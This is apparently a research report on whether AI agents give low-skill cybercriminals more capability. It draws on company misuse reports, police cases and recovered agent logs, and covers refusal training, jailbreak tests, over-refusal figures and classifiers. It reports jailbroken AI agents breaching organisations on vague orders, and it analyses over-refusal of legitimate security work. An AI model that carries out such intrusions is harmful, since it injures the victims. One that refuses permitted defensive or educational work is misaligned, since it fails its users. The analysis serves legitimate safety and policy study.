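Anthropic introduces these cases under the heading "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". They are good evidence that one person or a small group can now do work that used to need a team, but weaker evidence about what novices can do. Two of the four operations involved an established criminal collective and a suspected state group, and the students had relevant training. The activist comes closest to a lone amateur, but Anthropic does not say what the activist could do before using Claude.

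The ShinyHunters cases contain one sign that operators need less understanding than before. According to Anthropic, the operators often gave the AI a general goal and may not have understood the systems they were stealing from. In one theft, AI agents did nearly all the work and collected login credentials from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. This fits the prediction that offenders will have working attacks they cannot explain, though these offenders seem to have been experienced in other parts of cybercrime.

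People still chose the targets, reviewed what the agents had stolen and decided how to make money from it. Anthropic also says that humans directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, so more automation did not always mean more harm.

Some of the skill needed for an attack may now lie in organising AI agents, which people can teach each other. In one of the influence campaigns in the same report, a user was building a course to teach others the AI workflow. Newcomers might therefore learn how to use AI from another person rather than ask AI to teach them an attack.

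Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones, so readers can't use them to estimate how many offenders use agents or how many beginners fail. People who ask for help with an attack and then give up might never appear in such a report. Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm people cause with AI than without it, and judges it by speed, scale and depth. This is the right comparison in principle, but the cases have no control group, so investigators have to estimate what would have happened without AI.

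News coverage can make this evidence look broader than it is. For example, CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes the main cases and includes the warning about typical misuse, but its account of those cases comes from Anthropic.

### What OpenAI and Google have found

In its October 2025 report, OpenAI described a less dramatic change, with offenders fitting AI into their existing ways of working. CyberScoop noted that they were mostly making established hacking methods faster or larger in scale. The Russian-speaking users whom OpenAI had traced through Telegram wanted help with programs for stealing passwords and controlling other people's computers. According to IT Brew (2025), the models refused requests that were "clearly malicious and lacked any legitimate application". Those refusals would not cover requests with a possible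 lawful use, which may include much of what a beginner needs to learn.

OpenAI's more recent reports are mostly about other kinds of misuse, so they are hard to compare with Anthropic's hacking cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) covers scams and influence operations. The scammers used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and more like a native speaker's. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*, in August the company banned accounts that people in Cambodia were using for romance, investment and fake-police fraud. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) covers an October report about propaganda.

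For a fraudster, polished messages may be worth more than a lesson in programming, and they require no learning.

Google sees a wider range of attacks than a company that has only its own chatbot's records. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) drew on the use of Google's Gemini models and the work of Mandiant, Google's incident response business, for its May findings. Mandiant's investigators start with a break-in and work backwards, so they can find successful attacks in which the attacker used another company's model or an open-weight one.

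Google's reports from later in 2026 also describe attackers moving from asking AI for advice to using AI agents. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that attackers used agents to break into a cloud system and then plan, build and run a large password-theft campaign, all in under six hours. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* adds that Google had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack.

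In November, Google announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". The Hill reported that the company had raised its assessment to "Stage 5", in which AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved (Mancini, 2026). Google also said that attackers were using AI to study software updates and build attacks on the flaws those updates fixed, with no human involved in that part of the work. Its chief analyst, John Hultquist, said the attacks exploited known problems faster and on a larger scale, and did not depend on groundbreaking methods.

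Google and Anthropic both report a shift to agents, which is stronger evidence than either company's reports alone, especially as Google also uses data from break-ins. But both companies have commercial reasons to emphasise this shift. Google's announcement promoted its own AI security products, and Anthropic's reports disclose its failures but also advertise its safeguards. Collier and Clayton's warning about security companies with something to sell applies to AI companies too, although an AI company also risks embarrassment when it admits that criminals used its model.

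Neither kind of data reveals much about how an attacker learned. Hultquist told reporters that one could assume all threat actors were using AI "in some capacity", which could mean anything from translating an email to running many AI agents. Investigators of a break-in can recover tools and stolen files, but they often do not know who the attacker was, let alone what that person could do before using AI.

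## Police cases and recovered logs: offenders with little training

News reports in 2026 said that four people with little or no training had committed serious cybercrime with AI. But one of them had hacked professionally for three years, and another could already program. The other two seem to have known much less, but AI agents did most of their hacking, and there is little sign that either tried to learn how it worked.

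Police cases and recovered logs can provide some details that company reports leave out. Police can identify a suspect and find out what work they used to do. Researchers who recover an agent's logs can read the offender's requests. Anthropic did not publish such requests for the ransomware seller it reported in August 2025.

| Case | Source of the main account | Legal position when reported |
|---|---|---|
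| 15-year-old in Japan | Authorities, through the press | Detained on suspicion |
| 32-year-old in South Korea | Police statement, through the press | In custody, with the case before prosecutors |
| Amateur who breached 14 companies | Private researchers who had his logs | Researchers think they know who he is; no reported charge |
| French-speaking operator | A security company that found his server | Known by an alias; no reported arrest |

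None of the accounts reports a conviction. No court has yet tested what the police and researchers say about these people.

### A teenager who could already program

IBTimes UK's *How a 15-Year-Old Used ChatGPT to Wipe 46,812 Accounts* (2026) reported in July that Japanese authorities had detained a high school student suspected of using ChatGPT to build software for an attack on Bandai Namco Filmworks. The attack disrupted Bandai Channel, an anime streaming service, and deleted 46,812 accounts. The student faces charges of obstructing business and reportedly said he held no grudge against the company.

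IBTimes UK calls him a "self-taught programmer", so he could probably write some code before he asked ChatGPT for help. He is accused of building a program with ChatGPT's help, which could mean that ChatGPT wrote the whole program, fixed his mistakes or explained how to write it. Only the last is clearly tutoring. His conversations with ChatGPT might show which it did, and investigators could also ask him to explain the program or change it without help.

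The authorities may have no reason to do this, because a charge of obstructing business concerns the disruption, not how much he learned. Japan's family courts, which normally handle suspects his age, also hold hearings in private, so the evidence may never become public.

The case is weak evidence that chatbots make attackers more capable. The National Crime Agency found that teenagers were already using videos and hired tools to disrupt online services before ChatGPT existed. This student may have done something those teenagers could not, but the amount of damage is not evidence of that, because deleting many accounts is not necessarily harder than deleting a few.

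### A former professional in South Korea

In October 2026, police in Seoul announced that they had broken up a group suspected of stealing 8.2 million records from more than 90 organisations, including hospitals, private academies and businesses, according to The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026). 박 (2026) gives a more detailed account in *'모두의 AI 해킹' 시대 왔나…개인정보 820만건 탈취 일당 덜미*, a headline that begins "Has the age of 'AI hacking for everyone' arrived?"

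The alleged ringleader, aged 32, had no degree in computing. He had studied arts and sports, and told investigators that he learned hacking from YouTube and blogs (何, 2026, *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資*). But from 2019 to 2022 he worked for a security company, carrying out simulated attacks, and The Korea Times reports that he learned his skills there. He may have learned in both ways, but he was not a novice after three years of paid experience.

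Police say he began by running a tool that searches websites for weaknesses. At the end of August 2026 he started to rely heavily on AI, combining a coding agent with an open-source system that runs penetration tests by itself. He then broke into 60 organisations in 44 days.

If the other 30 or so break-ins happened during the previous year, the attacker averaged about one every 12 days without agents and more than one a day with them, roughly a 16-fold increase. Some of the increase may have come from longer hours or easier targets, and 박 reports that the attacker became indiscriminate about whom he attacked. Even so, the increase is large enough that AI probably accounts for much of it.

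This case is weak support for the police's conclusion that AI is making it easier for newcomers to commit cybercrime, because the suspect had relevant experience and had allegedly been breaking into organisations for almost a year before he used AI heavily. It fits better with the view that AI makes skilled people more capable. It also gives some support to the police claim that a large hacking campaign no longer needs an organisation of professional hackers, although police accuse six other people of taking part in the crimes.

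The group made almost no money. It demanded 360 million won (about $272,000) from 38 organisations, and one of them paid 300,000 won (roughly $230). AI may have removed much of the work of breaking in, but getting victims to pay was still difficult. The group still stole people's records, including those of children at the private academies.

The initial accusation is narrower than the headline figures, covering about 900,000 records from the 15 organisations that had reported a breach. About 75 others had not reported one.

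### Fourteen companies and a stolen copy of Claude

*Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, published in June 2026 by the malware research group OALABS, describes more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The logs came from the working folder of an attacker who had taken over a server and was using it to attack other organisations. The server's owner noticed and, before cleaning the machine, downloaded the folder and passed it to OALABS.

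The logs recorded the attacker's orders, the tools the agents used and the models' written reasoning. He mostly used Claude, and many of his orders were vague. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote the attack code, checked that it had gained access and collected the data. OALABS concluded that the agent supplied much of the technical ability the attacker seemed to lack.

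At least 14 companies lost data. The agents also estimated what the data was worth and suggested ways to profit from it, but nothing in the logs confirmed that the hacker made any money. Kashif (2026) adds in *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* that the hacker tried to steal $4 million in cryptocurrency and failed.

The evidence that he was unskilled is good but indirect. OALABS and later news articles cite his vague orders, typing errors and carelessness about his own identity. But experienced people can also give vague orders, as the testers in the Shenzhen study did when they began by handing the agent the whole task. Typing errors may only mean someone is in a hurry or writing in a second language.

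He also had more practice than the word "amateur" suggests. The copy of Claude he used had belonged to a software developer whose server he had broken into in February, and he kept other stolen copies in his files. But Claude had helped with the February break-in too, so that break-in is little evidence of what he could have done alone. The logs do show that he hardly needed any skill of his own to get into 14 companies.

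### An operator who could not find his own files

SOCRadar, which sells information about cyber threats, found an even more complete record in November 2026. A French-speaking operator it calls BabidiGhost had left a server open to the internet, with his orders to an AI agent and the stolen data on it. *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he typed 1,801 orders in misspelled French in nine days.

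ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn’t* (2026) reports that an attacker could not find the files his AI agent had produced. This is better evidence of low skill than bad spelling is, because any competent hacker can find a file. The agent wrote the attack programs and changed its methods when a target's defences blocked it.

However, some of the skill the operator lacked came from other people rather than from AI. He used a jailbroken agent built with the tools of a more skilled French-speaking group, which SOCRadar had described in September. Without that group's work, he would have had to find another agent that would help him. Customers of booters similarly depend on people who know more than they do.

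He also typed 1,801 orders in nine days, about 200 a day, or one every five minutes for 16 hours a day. That is more work than the phrase "let an AI agent rob" in Faisal's headline suggests. The agent made 5,779 requests to its model in that time, only about three for each order. He contributed little expertise but a lot of attention, which fits the idea that persistence matters in cybercrime.

The agent targeted more than 50 organisations and data collections, mostly in Belgium, France and Switzerland. SOCRadar examined 14 targets closely:

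- The agent fully breached two of them and partly breached three.
- Four resisted its attacks.
- It only scouted the remaining five.

The main losses were an insurer's customer database and about 8.6 gigabytes of archives from more than 13 Belgian municipalities. ThreatRoundup notes that the agent found 49 internet addresses belonging to banks but could not reach any of them, so the headline about robbing banks overstates the findings. Every successful break-in relied on a basic weakness, such as outdated software or a poor password.

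The first report on the case described a nine-day operation that ended when the model's provider cut off the agent's access. A week later, SOCRadar's *BabidiGhost Metabase Takeovers* (2026) analysed a second server and found that the agent had taken over 1,093 servers in four weeks and breached several public bodies. ThreatRoundup's *One Man, One Jailbroken AI Agent, 1,093 Hijacked Metabase Servers* (2026) adds that the operation continued after the agent lost access. The agent tried 19,979 servers and succeeded with about 5.5% of them, and the recorded cost of using the model was about $27.

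A 5.5% success rate hardly matters to someone who can try 20,000 servers for the price of a meal, though it would discourage most people working by hand. The second server also shows how incomplete a case report can be. Investigators describe only the part of an operation they find, and anyone who had judged this one by the first nine days would have badly underestimated it.

### Orders, questions and learning

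An agent's logs record what an offender asked for and what happened next, including failures the offender might never have mentioned on a forum.

In the orders quoted from the last two cases, the offenders asked for results. In one, BabidiGhost told the agent to sort stolen customer records into 13 tidy files. In another, the agent was asked whether it had any cryptocurrency keys, "or whatever". These orders are closer to instructions to an employee than questions to a teacher, which fits the prediction that agents could make learning unnecessary.

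A few quoted orders cannot prove that nobody learned anything, because researchers tend to quote the most striking ones. A better test would be to sort all 1,801 messages into orders, questions about what to do next and requests for an explanation, then check whether the proportions changed over time. Someone who was learning should give more precise orders in the fourth week than in the first and catch more of the agent's mistakes.

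Trend Micro studied 200 sessions in which a Russian-speaking offender used Google's Gemini through a command-line agent between March and April 2026. The AI proposed improvements 59 times without being asked. This weakens the argument made on forums that AI helps only people who know what to ask for, although users still have to recognise which suggestions are worth accepting.

Recovered logs probably understate tutoring. OALABS could read everything because the agents ran on the server and stored their records there. Conversations with a chatbot in a browser normally stay in the user's account with the provider, so a hijacked server would not contain them. BabidiGhost could have asked another chatbot how networks work, and his agent's logs would not show it.

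The logs in the OALABS case also need careful reading because two people had used the same copy of Claude. Some sessions dated from the months when the developer was using it to design websites. A researcher who attributed one of those sessions to the attacker could credit him with programming knowledge he did not have.

### Mistakes that exposed them

The agents supplied technical ability but did not stop their users from revealing their identities. The man who breached 14 companies asked Claude to edit his CV, which contained his full name, location and education. He later confirmed his home internet address to the agent while investigating a possible break-in on one of his own machines. From this and other evidence, OALABS believes he is a young man living in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia.

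That other evidence matters because a CV in a shared set of logs could in principle belong to someone else. Private researchers also do not have to meet a criminal court's standard of proof.

BabidiGhost's open server exposed his orders, his command history and a link to a Telegram account. The Straits Times' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (2026) describes a similar discovery in a separate case, in which the security company CrowdStrike found personal details linked to a suspect while analysing sessions with an AI coding tool.

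One of the victims in the South Korean case filed a complaint in June 2026, and over the next few months police arrested the suspect's alleged accomplices. They identified the suspect from records of the hacking and arrested him on 15 October. They used their own AI system to help analyse the evidence.

Carelessness doesn't prove inexperience, because skilled people make these mistakes too. Cisco's Talos security group studied AI logs that hackers had accidentally exposed, and Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the findings covered hackers of all skill levels. The attacker whom Sophos found developing malware with a dozen agents had also left his files where investigators could read them.

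A successful attack also does not show that the attacker was an expert. Anthropic warned investigators in September 2026 that an attack's sophistication was no longer "a reliable signal" of who was behind it. To judge what a person could do without AI, investigators need a work history, earlier code or an interview. The South Korean case has the best evidence of this kind among the four, and that evidence leads to a very different account of the case.

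### What case reports can and cannot show

RAND's retest with agents used practice targets, but the logs recovered by OALABS and SOCRadar show that people with little apparent skill got similar help against real organisations. One well-documented case can be enough to show that this happens.

Neither case shows how much more the attacker could do with AI than without it. Without agents, BabidiGhost might have given up, or he might have rented a service and attacked fewer targets. The before-and-after figures from South Korea come closer to measuring this, but they describe an experienced attacker.

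We also can't estimate from these cases how common such offenders are. Only two of the four, the man who breached 14 companies and BabidiGhost, seem to have had little skill. Two known cases would imply about 20 such offenders if investigators learn about one in ten, but about 2,000 if they learn about one in 1,000. Nobody knows which figure is closer, because offenders who keep their servers private and never upload a CV may go unnoticed.

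Even an accurate count of successful offenders would not give a success rate, because it leaves out the people who tried and failed. Two thousand successes would be a 50% success rate if 4,000 people had tried, but 1% if 200,000 had. Someone who spends a weekend directing an AI agent, gets nowhere and loses interest leaves no victim to report the attempt to the police.

News coverage also distorts the evidence, because reporters are more likely to cover an untrained person who hacks with AI than one who uses a rented tool. If half of untrained offenders switched from rented tools to AI agents, newspapers would report a wave of new amateurs even if their total number stayed the same. Reporters can also describe an offender's background selectively, as when they lead with a suspect's arts and sports degree and mention his security job later.

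Police could collect better evidence by recording the same facts about everyone they identify as committing a given type of offence, whether or not AI was involved. The National Crime Agency's follow-up of young people in denial-of-service incidents was a step in this direction. If officers also recorded each person's training, use of AI and ability to explain the attack, they could at least compare offenders who used AI with those who did not. The comparison would still leave out offenders who were never caught.

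## Tests of refusal: what safety training stops and what it lets through

The man who breached 14 companies mostly used Claude, although Anthropic trains Claude to refuse requests to attack other people's computers. Refusal works best when a request is plainly criminal, and much less well when someone wants to be taught, because attackers and legitimate students can ask for the same security lesson.

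### How a model learns to refuse

A language model that has only learned to predict text has no particular tendency to refuse. Developers add one afterwards, in stages.

Providers start with a written policy. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company's safeguards team writes the rules for using Claude and how outside experts test them with difficult requests to find gaps. Some rules are quite specific. With Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic began to allow searches for security flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. It still blocked the same searches in compiled programs, because attackers use that kind of search more often.

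The next stage uses example answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains how OpenAI produces them. OpenAI gives a model a request along with the relevant policy and tells it to consult the policy before answering. A second model filters out unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the model on the remaining answers with the policy removed from the request, so it learns to apply the policy without being shown it.

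In reinforcement learning, the next stage, the model writes answers to many requests, a separate reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Before release, Anthropic tests the trained model with clear violations, ambiguous requests and long conversations. Claude models grade the answers, and people check the grading. If the tests reveal a problem, Anthropic can change the reward model and train further.

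Safety training makes a model tend to refuse harmful requests, but small differences in wording can change whether it does. Yuan and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model two differently worded requests for the same hazardous technical details. It answered one in full and refused the other.

### Judging the answer as well as the request

Older safety training taught models to help fully with safe requests and refuse unsafe ones. With GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI moved to an approach it calls safe completion. The model can still help fully or refuse, but it can also give a general explanation that leaves out operational detail. If it refuses, it should briefly say why and offer a safe alternative.

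The main change is to the reward. OpenAI scores each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness (h) and from 0 to 1 for safety (s), and multiplies the two scores:

reward = h × s

An answer can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or by offering a good alternative. The scores in this example are invented.

| Answer to a request with lawful and criminal uses | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
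|---|---|---|---|
| Full working detail | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly general, with one risky detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| General explanation and a safe alternative | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Training on these rewards would push the model towards the general explanation, because a bare refusal gets little reward despite being perfectly safe, and full detail gets none, however useful it is.

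OpenAI rewrote its policy to match. Its models used to refuse anything that too closely resembled a request for advice on wrongdoing. Now they should refuse if the answer would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". Step-by-step procedures and troubleshooting both count towards lowering that barrier, so the policy covers the kind of help a stuck beginner most needs. If a user clearly states a harmful aim, the model should refuse to give even general information that it would give to anyone else.

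Yuan and colleagues tested the approach on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. More than half concerned illicit activity, including cybersecurity and biology, and the rest covered subjects such as hate speech and private data. GPT-5 and o3 each answered every prompt four times. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points for dual-use requests and 10 points for malicious ones.

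GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so the researchers also trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. Safe completion again made answers to dual-use requests safer. The two versions were about equally safe on malicious requests overall, but the safe-completion version did slightly worse on those about illicit activity. Yuan and colleagues think its extra failures were probably less harmful.

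Human reviewers compared the same pair of models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the answers from the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful 53% of the time and the other answer 30% of the time.

These results are good evidence that a model can be less abrupt without becoming more dangerous in a single answer. They are weaker evidence about tutoring, because the researchers graded each answer separately and a learner's progress builds up over many answers. The reviewers also had a good record in general office work, which may not help someone notice the one line of a technical answer that an attacker was missing. Yuan and colleagues also did not report cybersecurity separately from other illicit activity.

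*ALTSTEER* (2026) also proposes more informative refusals, using a method that keeps the model's decision to refuse but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives.

### Why a lesson is harder to police than a tool

Using the same password on several websites is risky because a thief who gets it from one site can try it on the others. A student might ask a chatbot about this risk to prepare for an exam, an office manager to train staff, and a fraudster to choose a crime. The same answer is appropriate for all three, and refusing to give it would protect nobody.

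A request for help getting into a named neighbour's account includes a victim and an act, so the model can refuse without knowing anything else about the user. A request for finished malware often reveals its purpose also, because the program has to do something harmful. But an explanation of how networks or passwords work has no target until somebody applies it.

Many requests fall between these two. Yuan and colleagues give account recovery as an example of dual use, since methods for getting back into your own account might also work on someone else's. A good answer sends the user to the website's official recovery process, which checks who they are and serves the real owner just as well. A security student working on a legal exercise is harder to help, because the exercise may require the detail that a safe answer leaves out.

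The model has only the conversation, and perhaps some information about the account, from which to infer a user's intentions. An offender can claim, just as a legitimate user might, that a task is for a course or an authorised test, and the model usually can't check. Intent is difficult to judge even after the fact. Yuan and colleagues used an AI model to sort their prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious, and found that it labelled some arguably dual-use requests as malicious.

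Asking users why they want something may help a little. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns earlier in a conversation than previous models, for instance by asking what a requested item is for before making it. Honest users can explain their purpose and careless offenders may reveal theirs, but others will have prepared a false answer.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, describes a different partial solution. OpenAI trained Astra with two boundaries for refusal. The standard boundary allows many dual-use requests, while the stricter one, used for accounts OpenAI considers higher risk, rules out most of them. Refusals can therefore depend on evidence from outside the conversation, but a student whom OpenAI wrongly considers risky would lose a lot of legitimate help.

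Some requests also look harmless individually but serve a harmful aim together. Models rarely refused such requests in tests by Che, Poveda and colleagues, in *Script Kiddie Uplift*. The same researchers had 38 novices make 101 attempts at eight tasks. With code written by AI models from mid-2025, novices got 0.88 of a step further on average than with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). A second analysis, which compared results task by task, also found a gain, but it was not statistically significant. The gain is modest, but it suggests that undetected help can still be useful to a beginner.

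### Recent test results

A refusal rate means little on its own, because a model that refused everything would score 100%. Tests therefore also need harmless requests to measure over-refusal, which means refusing a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. Meta began publishing tests called CyberSecEval in 2023 and added a measure of over-refusal in 2024, but the models tested then are now long out of date.

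OpenAI's main cybersecurity safety test for Astra uses three collections of real chats and five sets of tasks for agents, so it covers what a model does more than what it teaches. OpenAI scores each result from 0, for clearly disallowed behaviour, to 1, for safe, allowed behaviour. It then averages the sources within each kind so that large sources do not outweigh small ones. These scores are not refusal rates, because a safe general explanation can score as high as a refusal.

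OpenAI's biology results show the trade-off more plainly. Astra scored 0.998 for safety on the most severe requests, compared with 0.943 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.970 on dual-use requests, compared with 0.911. But Astra refused 2.2% of harmless requests, twice Sol's 1.1%. OpenAI says that in its general safety tests, Astra handled harmful requests more safely and also refused fewer harmless ones, so the overall results hide the increase in unnecessary refusals in biology.

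Anthropic found a similar trade-off in cybersecurity. Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more legitimate ones. Later models seem to balance the two better. Opus 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model on harmless requests in general. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as the company's other recent models, while still helping with dual-use and harmless security work.

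Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a similar document for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google updated in October 2026. Readers cannot use these reports to tell which company's models refuse best, because companies choose their own requests and decide for themselves what counts as safe. OpenAI also warns readers not to compare scores in its older system cards with those in its newest ones, because the policies, graders and test questions keep changing. It fills some tests with cases that its earlier models handled badly, so a 3% failure rate on such a test does not mean that 3% of ordinary users with bad intentions get help.

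Refusal behaviour can also disappear from one version of a model to the next. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that rarely refused requests in one biology test when OpenAI switched off the model's separate classifiers. The previous model had refused under the same conditions. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in that test. Versions with all their safeguards on had refused throughout. The failure was in biology, but the same kind of failure could occur in cybersecurity training.

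### What defenders and students lose

OpenAI's figures for defensive work are the clearest measure of what legitimate users lose. The company tested its models with and without Daybreak Blue, a form of access for approved organisations that do defensive security work. One task was to write a proof of concept, which demonstrates that a flaw can be exploited and helps defenders decide what to fix first. Another was red-teaming, an authorised attack that tests an organisation's defences.

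| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra with Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a proof of concept | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Red-teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

The percentages are task completion rates. With this access, both models also completed all the work on finding, analysing and patching flaws. Astra still fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of advanced cybersecurity work, much of which Daybreak Blue is not meant to allow.

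Without special access, a defender gets almost no help from Astra with a proof of concept, although the model can clearly write one. OpenAI withholds this help on purpose, so the gap is more a drawback of its policy than a series of mistakes. The figures don't measure refusal training alone, because other safeguards may have blocked some of the work.

How much refusals hinder students is harder to measure, because these tests do not distinguish students from other users. RAND's trial gives a rough indication, since half of the participants with AI access encountered a refusal during a lawful exercise. Refusals can also affect which model people choose, as they did for the Shenzhen researchers.

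Even when a model rarely refuses legitimate questions, its mistaken refusals can affect more people than its correct ones. Suppose a company receives a million security questions, 1% of them malicious, and its model refuses 99% of the malicious questions and 2% of the legitimate ones. The model would refuse 9,900 malicious questions and 19,800 legitimate ones.

| Invented case | Questions | Refusals |
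|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 10,000 | 9,900 |
| Legitimate | 990,000 | 19,800 |

Two out of three refusals go to people who have done nothing wrong. Whether that is acceptable depends on what each refusal prevents. Stopping one ransomware attack could justify frustrating many students, but refusing to explain a standard textbook term prevents very little.

### Casual requests and persistent users

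Refusal works best against direct requests. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an outside tester sent Claude Fable 5 harmful requests about planning attacks, developing exploits and avoiding detection, and tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The model complied with none of the requests. However, each request was a single message, and Fable 5 had classifiers as well as safety training, so the test does not show what training alone would stop.

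Anthropic now relies on that combination for its most capable models. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two share an underlying model and the publicly available version has stronger safeguards.

Casual users are probably the easiest to discourage, because an hour of rewording requests may be enough to make them give up. Some young offenders do not realise they are breaking the law, and a refusal that explains this might do more good than a bare one, though none of these tests measured what people did afterwards. Complaints on the forums suggest that refusals can also slow down people who know they are breaking the law.

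Companies intentionally allow chatbots to provide general education. OpenAI's policy, for example, allows a broad overview of how car thieves commonly work, but not detailed instructions. The same approach lets a beginner learn what malware is, how programs communicate and why old software is dangerous. A patient beginner could learn a lot of computing this way before asking for anything a model would refuse. If a model refuses to explain something already public, the user can usually find it with a search engine and loses only the convenience of asking a chatbot.

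Persistent deception is a harder problem, because the user has many chances and the model has to refuse every time. In OpenAI's test for this, the model passes a series of attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If a model resisted 99% of attempts, and each attempt were independent, someone who made 100 would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If it resisted 99.9%, that chance would fall to about 10%. Real attempts are not independent, because a model may refuse every version of a request, while a jailbreak that works once may keep working until the company fixes it.

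OpenAI expects that some widely usable jailbreaks will exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make them slow and expensive to find. Its own testers found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and the company then added protections against them. The testers could read the model's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal safety rules, which an ordinary offender cannot do. One part of this testing used about 200,000 hours of computing time on specialised AI chips.

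## Limits beyond refusal: data filtering, monitoring, identity checks and bans

Besides training a model to refuse requests, AI companies can limit what it learns, screen requests, identify customers and close accounts. The last three measures work only while the company controls access to the model.

### Removing hacking material before training

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model whose files it planned to publish by 4 November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training. As that training increased, the model got better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both from the version it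 meant to release and kept the general coding tasks.

The company also trained a version without these cuts, which allowed a direct comparison. In its test, a model received the source code of a program with a recently disclosed flaw, plus a short hint, and had three attempts to exploit the flaw. Constantin (2026) reports the results in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

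| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the data cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

Filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but it cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. The model had three attempts at each task, which probably makes the effect of filtering look smaller than it is. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the model would succeed on about 54% of single attempts without filtering and 43% with it.

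These figures all come from Moonshot, but they are fairly credible on the main point because a company has little reason to invent a result that makes its own safeguard look weak. Moonshot's aim was also limited. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes the company as trying not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with an open release. A model can meet that standard and still be very good at hacking, as long as some closed model is better.

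The most likely reason for the small effect is that ordinary programming skill also helps with exploiting flaws. A model that reads code closely and corrects its own errors can already do much of what that requires, and Moonshot wanted to keep those abilities.

The test measured what the model could do, so it is only indirect evidence about tutoring. Removing security material may also have made the model worse at explaining security to students and offenders, but Moonshot's scores do not show whether it did. One advantage of filtering over refusal training is that a person who downloads the model cannot get at material it never learned by removing a safeguard.

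### Four categories of request

Once people are using a model, its provider can screen conversations with classifiers, separate automated systems that label requests or answers and can block them. Anthropic has published the four categories its cybersecurity classifiers use for Claude Fable 5.

| Category | Examples | Intended response in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Making or debugging malware, ransomware, denial-of-service attacks | Block everything |
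| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Secure coding, fixing known flaws, certifications and education | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

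Most ordinary teaching falls into the benign category, which includes questions about historical flaws and the widely known security practices that schools and textbooks teach. The classifiers are therefore not supposed to stop a beginner from learning how networks work or how a famous attack happened.

Anthropic says that legitimate penetration testing differs from crime in who is doing it and with what authorisation, and a classifier can rarely establish either. So a student working on a lawful practice attack would probably be blocked along with an offender. Debugging malware is prohibited, but debugging an ordinary program or taking malware apart to understand it is benign.

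Anthropic uses a form of uplift to decide which searches for software flaws to block. It aims to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find, and treats searches for easier flaws as low risk. A request could therefore become low risk because a competitor released a better model, even with no change to Fable 5.

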